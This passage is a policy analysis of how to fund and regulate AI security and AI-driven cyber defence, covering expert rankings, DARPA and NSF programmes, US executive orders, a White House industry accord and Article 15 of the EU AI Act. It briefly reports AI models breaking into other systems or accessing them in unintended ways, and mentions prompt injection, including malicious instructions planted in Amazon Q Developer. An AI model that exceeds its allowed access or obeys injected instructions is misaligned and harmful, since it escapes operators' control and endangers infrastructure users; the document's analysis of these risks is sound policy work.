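Gekker and colleagues published their ranking in July 2026. They interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take. The researchers then searched for existing work on all 68 resulting projects.

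They produced two top-ten lists, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Online hub of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Specifications for expert attack testing |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
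| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for agents |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | Studying how AI might attack the computers it runs on |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information on threats and incidents |
| 7 | Auditing AI companies and systems | Technical standards for AI security |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysing how AI abilities could affect society |
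| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | Government background checks for staff |

The lists differ because of how Gekker and colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness:

importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that all the teams working on a problem contribute equally, so a fifth team gets credit for a fifth of the result. The resource hub has an importance of only 8.75, but one or two people could start it and few others are doing the same, so its denominator is about 4 and it scores 2.29. Confidential computing has an importance of 42.73, but its denominator is around 2,000, so it scores 0.02.

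The cost-effectiveness list is therefore a good guide for a small team with a year to spare, but a poor one for a government. A large budget can pay for difficult work, and a government that funded only the hub would soon run out of things to fund. The formula also ignores the size of existing projects. In security research, a fifth team can be worth more than a fifth of the result, since Nasr and colleagues learned how weak 12 defences were by retesting other people's work.

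Small changes in opinion can also reorder the importance list. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. With 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by 6.4 points. Two such changes would have moved formal verification from ninth place to first.

Using AI to write more secure code is the only project on either list that is clearly AI for defence. Information sharing could help with both tasks, and most of the other projects concern securing AI. Gekker and colleagues counted defensive AI tools as part of AI security, so participants could have ranked more such tools highly. But the organisers had invited people to discuss AI security, and a workshop of hospital network managers might well have produced a different list.

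Some of the researchers behind the ranking could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells attack testing and audits to AI developers, and two of them own shares in it. Specifications for attack testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and audits ranked seventh for importance. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

Gekker and colleagues declare these interests. RAND, a US research organisation that co-produced the paper, sent it to reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations. They received the full declaration and had to consider whether the method could favour the companies involved. This is a stronger check than most such papers get. But reviewers can't tell what people who were never invited would have said, and RAND reviewed a paper by its own researchers that relies on RAND's security levels.

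Both panels considered confidential computing and the protection of model weights important but difficult, and neither group of organisers could easily have produced this agreement through its choice of method. A water company, however, would benefit more from permission frameworks for agents and better tests of reliability, because stolen weights are the vendor's problem. Both rankings focus on the most advanced general-purpose models, so they offer little guidance on the forecasting models and controllers that a utility is likely to use first.

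### The National Academies' planned agenda

In 2026, the National Academies addressed the two tasks in separate projects. A meeting on 20 and 21 April, requested by the National Science Foundation (NSF), covered the security of AI. The June consultation by Bliss and colleagues dealt mainly with AI in attack and defence. Galvin (2026) reported that the consultation called for stronger security practices, better software, faster responses to threats and more intelligence sharing.

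The statement of task in the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes protecting AI systems and largely leaves aside what AI can do for attackers and defenders. Its questions are where conventional security models fail for AI, which weaknesses are new, and what research looks promising. The meeting had sessions on defining AI security, adapting established security principles, securing agents, measuring security and, last, research priorities.

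The separation was not strict. According to the meeting's programme, Kathleen Fisher opened the first session with a talk on how AI, cybersecurity and formal methods are converging, and the next speaker spoke about AI's role in cybersecurity. Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois then argued for shorter research cycles.

The National Science Foundation's grant record, *EAGER*, lists $250,000 for the meeting and an issue paper, from September 2025 to August 2026. In August the National Academies still listed the paper as in progress. Once published, it should help funders choose between projects on securing AI, but its terms of reference don't call for comparing those projects with using AI to repair a hospital's old software.

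### Programmes and budgets

DARPA has paid for both tasks. For AI in defence, it ran the AI Cyber Challenge with the health research agency ARPA-H and leading AI companies. Prizes in the final totalled $8.5 million, including $4 million for the winner (DARPA, 2025). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems are open source, so anyone can use them.

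DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme funded research on securing AI systems against altered inputs. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. The researchers released their tools for others to use and passed them to the Pentagon's AI office.

A newer programme, SABER, looks for weaknesses in military AI systems already in service. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI systems in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data. A utility faces the same gap between laboratory and field. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER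 contract.

| Programme | Purpose | Published figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | AI for defence | $8.5 million | Prizes in the final |
| GARD | Security of AI | $10 million | One year's budget request |
| SABER | Security of AI | $3.9 million | One company's contract |
| National Academies meeting and paper | Security of AI | $250,000 | The whole project |
| Safeguarded AI | Both | £59 million | The whole programme |
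| Hewlett Foundation initiative | Includes protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks | $100 million | A pledge for five years |

Nobody can add up these figures to find how much each task gets, because one is a prize fund, another is a single year's request and a third is one of several possible contracts. To allow a comparison, agencies would have to label each grant as AI for defence, security of AI or both, and publish what they actually spent.

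DARPA and the NSF have since launched AI Forge, a programme to make AI understandable, controllable and resistant to attack. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* reports that the two agencies invited comments from universities and companies until 22 June 2026.

Other countries' programmes are just as hard to compare. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's grants as among the most developed public funding for AI safety, but gives no total budget. Germany and Japan have built institutes that test AI but so far don't pay for outside research. Canada's research council and signals intelligence agency jointly fund projects on robust and secure AI, each worth several million Canadian dollars. Italy has set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the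 money goes to companies as venture capital.

The European Commission's July 2026 plan would fund both research on making models resist attack and a large competition for AI that repairs software flaws. When the Paris Peace Forum's paper came out, it was unclear whether any of the money would go to independent researchers.

The Hewlett Foundation, a private donor, spent $160 million on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2023, when its programme ended as planned. The foundation's new $100 million pledge comes to $20 million a year. AI safety donors have spent more, but hardly any of their money has gone to work that combines AI and cybersecurity.

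The Paris Peace Forum also estimates that for every $400 invested in advancing AI, donors give about $1 to research on AI safety and security. But the paper puts investment at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and donations at about $200 million, a ratio of at least 1,000 to 1. Both ratios leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety and security, so neither can show how neglected the work is.

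The paper's stronger argument is that how funders distribute money matters more than the total. AI and cybersecurity researchers apply to different funders, whose reviewers often know only one of the two fields. A proposal to test an AI agent on a realistic hospital network may look too applied to one funder and too experimental to the other. If neither will pay for the test, a larger budget for either field does little for the hospital.

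Money also arrives slowly. A representative of an American donor told the Paris Peace Forum's researchers that five months from call to payment was the best case. Early in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every 4.7 months. A study of one model may therefore be out of date before the first payment arrives. Funders with slow procedures should favour work that outlasts any one model, such as ways of separating instructions from data, secure hardware or reusable test methods.

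### Reasons for public money

Some research is worth far more to everyone together than to any one buyer. Suppose a good test of control-room assistants would cost $5 million to develop and save each of 1,000 utilities $50,000. The total benefit is $50 million, but no utility would spend $5 million to save $50,000. If a public agency paid for the test and published it, all the utilities could use it.

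A private company could also develop the test and charge for it. That works for many security products but less well for tests, because buyers need to inspect a test before they trust it, and once it is public they have little reason to pay. A finding that a popular defence does not work is even harder to sell. It may save customers a great deal of money, but the defence's vendor does not want them to hear it.

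Independent researchers also need access to models that only a few companies control. The Paris Peace Forum points out that developers can withdraw this access, and that researchers with small computing budgets tend to underestimate what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may have reason to understate its model's abilities if this helps it meet a regulatory standard. Public money can pay for the computing, but researchers will get access only if companies agree or the law requires it.

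Some defences need resources that only governments have. RAND grades AI developers' security in levels. Gekker and colleagues estimate that, with private investment, AI companies could reach level 3, which protects against moderately skilled attackers, in about a year, and level 4, which protects against highly skilled ones, in two to three years. Level 5, which protects against governments with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies, for example to build isolated sites and identify foreign agents among the staff.

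A company would probably stop short of level 5 even if it could build everything itself, because each layer costs much more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to share the cost or promise to buy from companies that reach a given level.

Politicians make a similar argument for using AI in defence. In a letter of 17 November 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged a national effort against AI-enabled attacks, arguing that individual companies could not solve a problem "that spans the entire digital economy". The committee's first priority is to use AI to find and repair flaws and block attacks. It wants NIST to develop ways to evaluate defensive AI tools, and CISA to help hospitals, utilities and small businesses adopt them faster.

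The letter also describes a problem where shared research would be useful. Major American banks have found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts, and sometimes cannot tell whether the customer or an attacker sent them. One bank could invent its own way of identifying agents, but an agent that pays bills from accounts at several banks would need one they all accept.

### What companies already have reason to fund

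Public money is wasted if it pays for something a company would have done anyway. Gekker and colleagues write that model weights now represent billions of dollars of research and development. A company that loses them gives that investment to a competitor, so it has a strong reason to pay for locks, encryption and background checks itself. Its customers also want agents that do not delete their files. On this view, AI companies should be left to secure their own products, and public money should fund AI-driven defence for hospitals and open-source projects that cannot pay for it.

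The same reasoning can favour the opposite division. Much of the research on AI for defence also has commercial sponsors, because security companies profit from selling intrusion detectors and flaw-finding tools. But a vendor earns little from showing that its assistant will behave well during a once-in-a-decade grid disturbance, because most buyers cannot tell a good demonstration from a poor one.

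Whether a project deserves public money therefore depends less on which task it belongs to than on who else would pay for it.

| | Companies have a strong reason to pay | Companies have little reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI for defence | Intrusion detection for large firms | Repairs to volunteer-run software, protection for small utilities |
| Security and reliability of AI | Protecting weights from criminals | Published tests, records of failures, protection from hostile governments |

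Little is known about how much companies spend on either task. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their count of existing efforts misses confidential work. A public agency may be about to fund work that a company is already doing, or has tried without success and never disclosed.

### Work that serves both tasks

Some projects help with both tasks, which makes the choice less important. Formal verification can prove that the software in a pump controller has no memory errors that attackers could exploit. It can also prove that the small program between an AI agent and the pump never passes on a speed above 80%. The first proof protects ordinary equipment and the second limits the damage from a hijacked or mistaken AI, but both require many of the same tools and skills.

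Kathleen Fisher's career shows how long such work can take to prove useful. At DARPA, she started a programme to build provably secure software for military vehicles, which Ammann cites as a precedent for Safeguarded AI. In 2023, DARPA named it the most influential of its programmes from a decade earlier. If DARPA had reviewed the early results annually, it might well have cancelled the programme. Fisher now runs ARIA, the agency that funds Safeguarded AI.

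Realistic test sites would also help with both tasks. Researchers could use a laboratory with real pumps, old controllers and a copy of a utility's office network to measure both how well an AI tool detects intruders and how easily an attacker can mislead it. The evaluation methods that the Senate Commerce Committee wants from NIST could also help with both if they covered false alarms and attacks on the tool as well as the number of threats it finds.

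Suppose a specialised project is worth 1 to its own task and nothing to the other, while a shared project of the same cost is worth 0.6 to each. A funder that values the tasks equally should prefer the shared project, which is worth 1.2 in total. But applicants will notice this preference and describe specialised work as shared, so the funder should ask them to name a measurable result for each task before it pays.

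### Dividing a fixed budget

Even if one task is clearly more productive, it should not necessarily get all the money, because the best projects go first and each further million buys less. As an illustration, let *x* be the money spent on AI for defence and *y* the money spent on securing AI, in millions of dollars. Suppose that quadrupling either sum doubles its benefit, and that AI for defence achieves twice as much with the same money. The total benefit is then

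2√*x* + √*y*

The division is best when the next dollar would do equal good in either task. This happens when *x* is four times *y*, so a budget of $100 million should be split into $80 million for *x* and $20 million for *y*. An equal split would achieve about 5% less, and spending everything on AI for defence about 11% less. A funder who is unsure of the right proportions therefore loses little by being somewhat wrong, but should give some money to both tasks.

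Other funders' spending can completely change how a public budget should be divided. Suppose the public budget is $100 million, and companies already spend $400 million on the same kinds of research into AI for defence and nothing on securing AI. The total is then $500 million, and the best division is $400 million for AI for defence and $100 million for securing AI. The companies already cover the defence share, so the whole public budget should go to securing AI, even though AI for defence is the more productive task. If the companies had spent their $400 million on securing AI instead, all the public money should go to AI for defence.

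This is why the missing figures on company spending matter more than another ranking by experts. A government could ask the largest AI and security companies in confidence how much they spend on each task, and publish only the combined totals. Companies would have some incentive to exaggerate, so the government should also ask what the money had produced.

The calculation assumes that small sums buy at least a little progress. That is doubtful for the areas of security engineering where O'Brien and colleagues' respondents thought $10 million over two years would not be enough to make progress. A donor who divided $20 million a year equally among the eight difficult areas would give each $5 million over two years, half the amount those respondents considered too small. Giving two areas $20 million each over the same period would be more likely to produce something an operator could install.

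## Will operators and AI companies secure AI without being required to?

Safeguards developed through research protect nobody until operators pay to install them. Much of the official advice on securing AI in infrastructure is voluntary, including NIST's Cyber AI Profile and the December 2025 guidance on operational technology. Supporters of this approach think companies will follow good advice because they lose money and customers when their security fails. They also expect detailed rules to go out of date quickly and to delay tools that defenders need. Critics reply that a company that saves money on security bears only a small part of the losses when the water or power goes off.

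### Who pays for an outage

Suppose a water company runs its pumps with AI, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut the annual chance of a serious outage from 3% to 1%. An outage would cost the company $4 million in repairs and lost sales, and its customers $30 million. Let *c* be the annual cost of the safeguard, *d* the reduction in the chance of an outage, *L* the company's own loss and *E* everyone else's. The company gains from buying the safeguard if

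*c* < *dL*

but society as a whole gains if

*c* < *d*(*L* + *E*)

The safeguard saves the company an average of 0.02 × $4 million = $80,000 a year, which is less than its price, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. It saves the company and its customers a combined $680,000 a year, more than three times its price. The company would break even on the safeguard if it had to pay $6 million, or a fifth, of its customers' losses. A court or regulator could make the company pay that share without specifying which safeguard it should use.

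Competition does little here, because households can't switch water companies. AI vendors do compete for customers, but software contracts often cap what they owe after a failure, sometimes at about a year's fees. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* accepts that AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property and users' privacy, but argues that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter".

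One of ARI's examples is Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that programmers install to help write code. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Amazon had plenty to lose from such an attack, but much of the damage would have been on its customers' computers. A single case can't show whether Amazon had spent too little on security or was just unlucky.

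### How many organisations check their AI tools

In the 2025 edition of the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of organisations, 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. The survey had 321 participants, according to Axios' *AI seen as biggest cyber disruptor of 2025* (2025).

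A year later, the share with such a process had risen to 64%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Of the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% checked them once. A sample of 321 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the 27-point rise is unlikely to be chance, although different organisations may have answered each time.

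The World Economic Forum's survey is the best evidence that organisations can improve quickly without a specific legal duty. But it is weak evidence of security, because the Forum asked only whether a process existed. An organisation could truthfully answer yes whether it spent three weeks attacking each tool or just sent the vendor a form to fill in.

In the same survey, 77% of organisations used AI for cyber defence, but only 64% had a process for checking AI tools. Between 13% and 36% therefore used AI for defence without such a process. Lack of knowledge or skills was an obstacle to using AI in defence for 54% of respondents. A legal duty to check AI tools would not by itself give organisations staff who know how to do it.

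### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It mostly concerns AI for defence. It created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, gave military and civilian agencies 30 days to make cyber defence a priority, and told the White House budget office to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws. These duties fall on federal agencies, so a private utility may accept the help on offer but doesn't have to do anything.

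The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, which the White House abandoned after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

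Very little of this concerns the security of AI itself. The NSA's test measures how well a model can hack other computers, not how easily an attacker could mislead or steal the model. A model that is poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme even if many control rooms depended on it. The order calls for safeguards against leaks and theft while the government has access to a model, but sets no standard for how developers protect their weights the rest of the time.

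A presidential memorandum signed three days later goes further. It requires national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several of them must also work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The government therefore asks for more as a customer than as a regulator. Hospitals would also benefit if vendors sold them the same product. But the government also wants to adopt AI quickly. ARI quotes a January memorandum in which Pete Hegseth told the military that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

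The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, and the Treasury, which has to set up the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) reports that the voluntary scheme was ready by August and that the White House went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies have more reason to volunteer when they know the government can do this, so if these four companies take part, that will not prove that voluntary schemes work.

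### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and giving his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Renaming AI does not make it more secure, though the definition could affect which products a future law covers.

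The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
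2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own check of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

Under the accord, the companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems or access them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of this kind in the preceding months. The accord therefore deals more directly with AI's own reliability than the June order does. But it lets each company decide what counts as adequate control, including how often a prompt injection may succeed. It also applies only to companies that develop AI, so it does not cover a utility that gives an AI agent the password to its pumps.

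The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Vice President Vance also prefers working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, disagrees. In May, when the White House was considering tests of models before their release, the institute's Anthony Aguirre welcomed this as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

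### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has chosen legal duties. Article 15 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their working lives. Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name:

- For accuracy, the provider has to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by what measure.
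- For robustness, the system has to cope with errors and faults, in itself or its surroundings. The provider can use backups and fail-safe plans for this, so a simple controller that takes over from the AI would help.
- For cybersecurity, the system has to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, tampered components, evasion and theft of confidential information.

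Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. A provider has to show that its measures suit the risk. It does not have to show that every attack fails, which nobody could do for prompt injection. European standards bodies are supposed to work out what this means in practice.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system in infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A model that schedules maintenance may well fall outside this category. In health care, the category includes AI in many medical devices. In finance, it includes AI that rates people's creditworthiness, but not AI that detects fraud.

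The preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Article 15 therefore doesn't cover an AI tool that can disconnect machines across a power company's network, if the tool is used only to stop intruders. Other EU laws set general security requirements for such products and the companies that use them, but they lack Article 15's specific list of attacks on AI. This is a large gap for anyone worried that attackers will target AI defenders.

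The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the technical standards were not ready, the EU changed the law in 2026 and delayed them until 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A utility could therefore buy a system in November 2027 and use it for years without the duties applying, unless the vendor's updates count as a significant change.

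A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. This shifts some of the cost of poor security back onto the provider. But for infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system and needs no outside approval. The voluntary American accord is stricter on this point because it calls for an independent auditor.

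The delay did not affect the EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to protect them and the computers that run them, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine the developers. An American company that sells such a model in Europe must therefore already do, by law, some of what it promised in Washington.

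### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The United States could also give AI a place in the system it uses to protect power and water. The president designates critical infrastructure sectors, and each has a federal agency that coordinates its protection. In August 2026 ARI proposed adding AI to the list, on three grounds:

1. Attackers can poison an AI system's training data, steal its weights or copy its abilities by asking it many questions. Federal rules were not designed for such attacks.
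2. Other industries depend on models from a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it.
3. AI and older infrastructure increasingly depend on each other.

The third ground includes a danger to the grid that can arise even if no AI model fails. Large data centres cluster in a few regions, and their protective equipment may disconnect them all during a disturbance. The grid then suddenly has far more power than it needs, which can destabilise it further. ARI also notes that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, so at least one government already treats data centres as targets.

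Designation would put one agency in charge of the sector. That agency could develop security standards with industry and identify the companies whose failure would do the most harm. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could. AI companies would also have to report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law. ARI also wants Congress to order an audit of data centres and give DARPA money for research on protecting them.

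In 2024 the government turned down similar proposals to designate space systems, because they were already part of so many other sectors, and the bioeconomy, because its risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that other agencies already regulated space systems, but no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that theft of model weights has no parallel elsewhere.

ARI's reply works better against the second reason than the first. AI is also part of many sectors, including the existing information technology sector. A separate AI sector could leave a hospital unsure whether to call the health agency or the AI agency when a diagnostic model fails. ARI's definition also includes power plants built on data centre sites, which might reasonably belong in the energy sector.

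A more serious objection is that designation mainly brings coordination. Water has been a designated sector for decades, but this did not prevent the recent attacks on hundreds of American water systems. If AI companies and utilities spend too little on security because other people bear the losses, a new coordinating agency will not change that unless it can also set requirements or make them pay for the losses.

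### What could be compared

The two approaches should eventually differ in the incidents companies report, the audits that take place and how long operators wait for new tools.

| | US federal approach | EU rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Companies mostly choose which AI failures to disclose | Providers must report serious and irreversible disruption within two days |
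| Audits | The accord calls for outside auditors but creates no legal duty | Providers assess themselves, and authorities can demand their records |
| Delay | Up to 30 days for the most capable models, if the developer agrees | Unknown, because the duties begin in December 2027 |

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents.

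The number of reported incidents is hard to interpret because it may rise when AI fails more often or when companies become more honest. Voluntary reports have revealed incidents that the EU's rule for infrastructure would miss, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models. A European provider would not have to report a near miss of that kind at a utility, and even a blackout might not count as "irreversible" if crews restored the power within hours. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so studying them would show sooner whether a safeguard works.

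Disasters are too rare to show quickly whether legal duties work better than voluntary rules. Suppose AI causes one serious outage per 100 operators a year under voluntary rules, and legal duties halve that rate. With 1,000 operators in each group, there would be about ten outages under voluntary rules and five under legal duties in the first year, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers would have to follow both groups for almost five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

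Audits would show sooner whether operators and AI companies secure AI without being required to if they all used the same planted attacks and the auditors published how many succeeded, without naming the operators. The number of completed audits would show much less, because a company can pass an audit of its paperwork and still have an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

Judging a delay also requires comparing the AI system with what the operator used in the meantime. If a rule makes a utility wait six months for a system that would have prevented two outages, the rule has done harm, but the delay was worthwhile if the extra testing reveals that the system would have caused two. Nobody has published figures for such a comparison under Article 15, and the cost of complying with it has only been estimated.

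Even with good data, a simple comparison of Europe and America could mislead. Vendors sell the same models in both places, so a model made safer for European customers would also protect American ones, and the law would seem to have made no difference. Researchers could also compare how carefully American power companies and water systems limit their AI systems. Large power companies have had to meet cybersecurity standards for well over a decade, while the federal government withdrew an attempt to require cybersecurity checks at water systems in 2023 after several states sued. However, power companies are larger and richer, which could also explain a difference.

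The best opportunity for a comparison may be within Europe, where similar systems will go on sale shortly before and after the compliance deadline of 2 December 2027. Regulators could run the same tests on both groups and record the same types of failure. They would have to start before the deadline, while vendors are still selling systems that do not have to comply.
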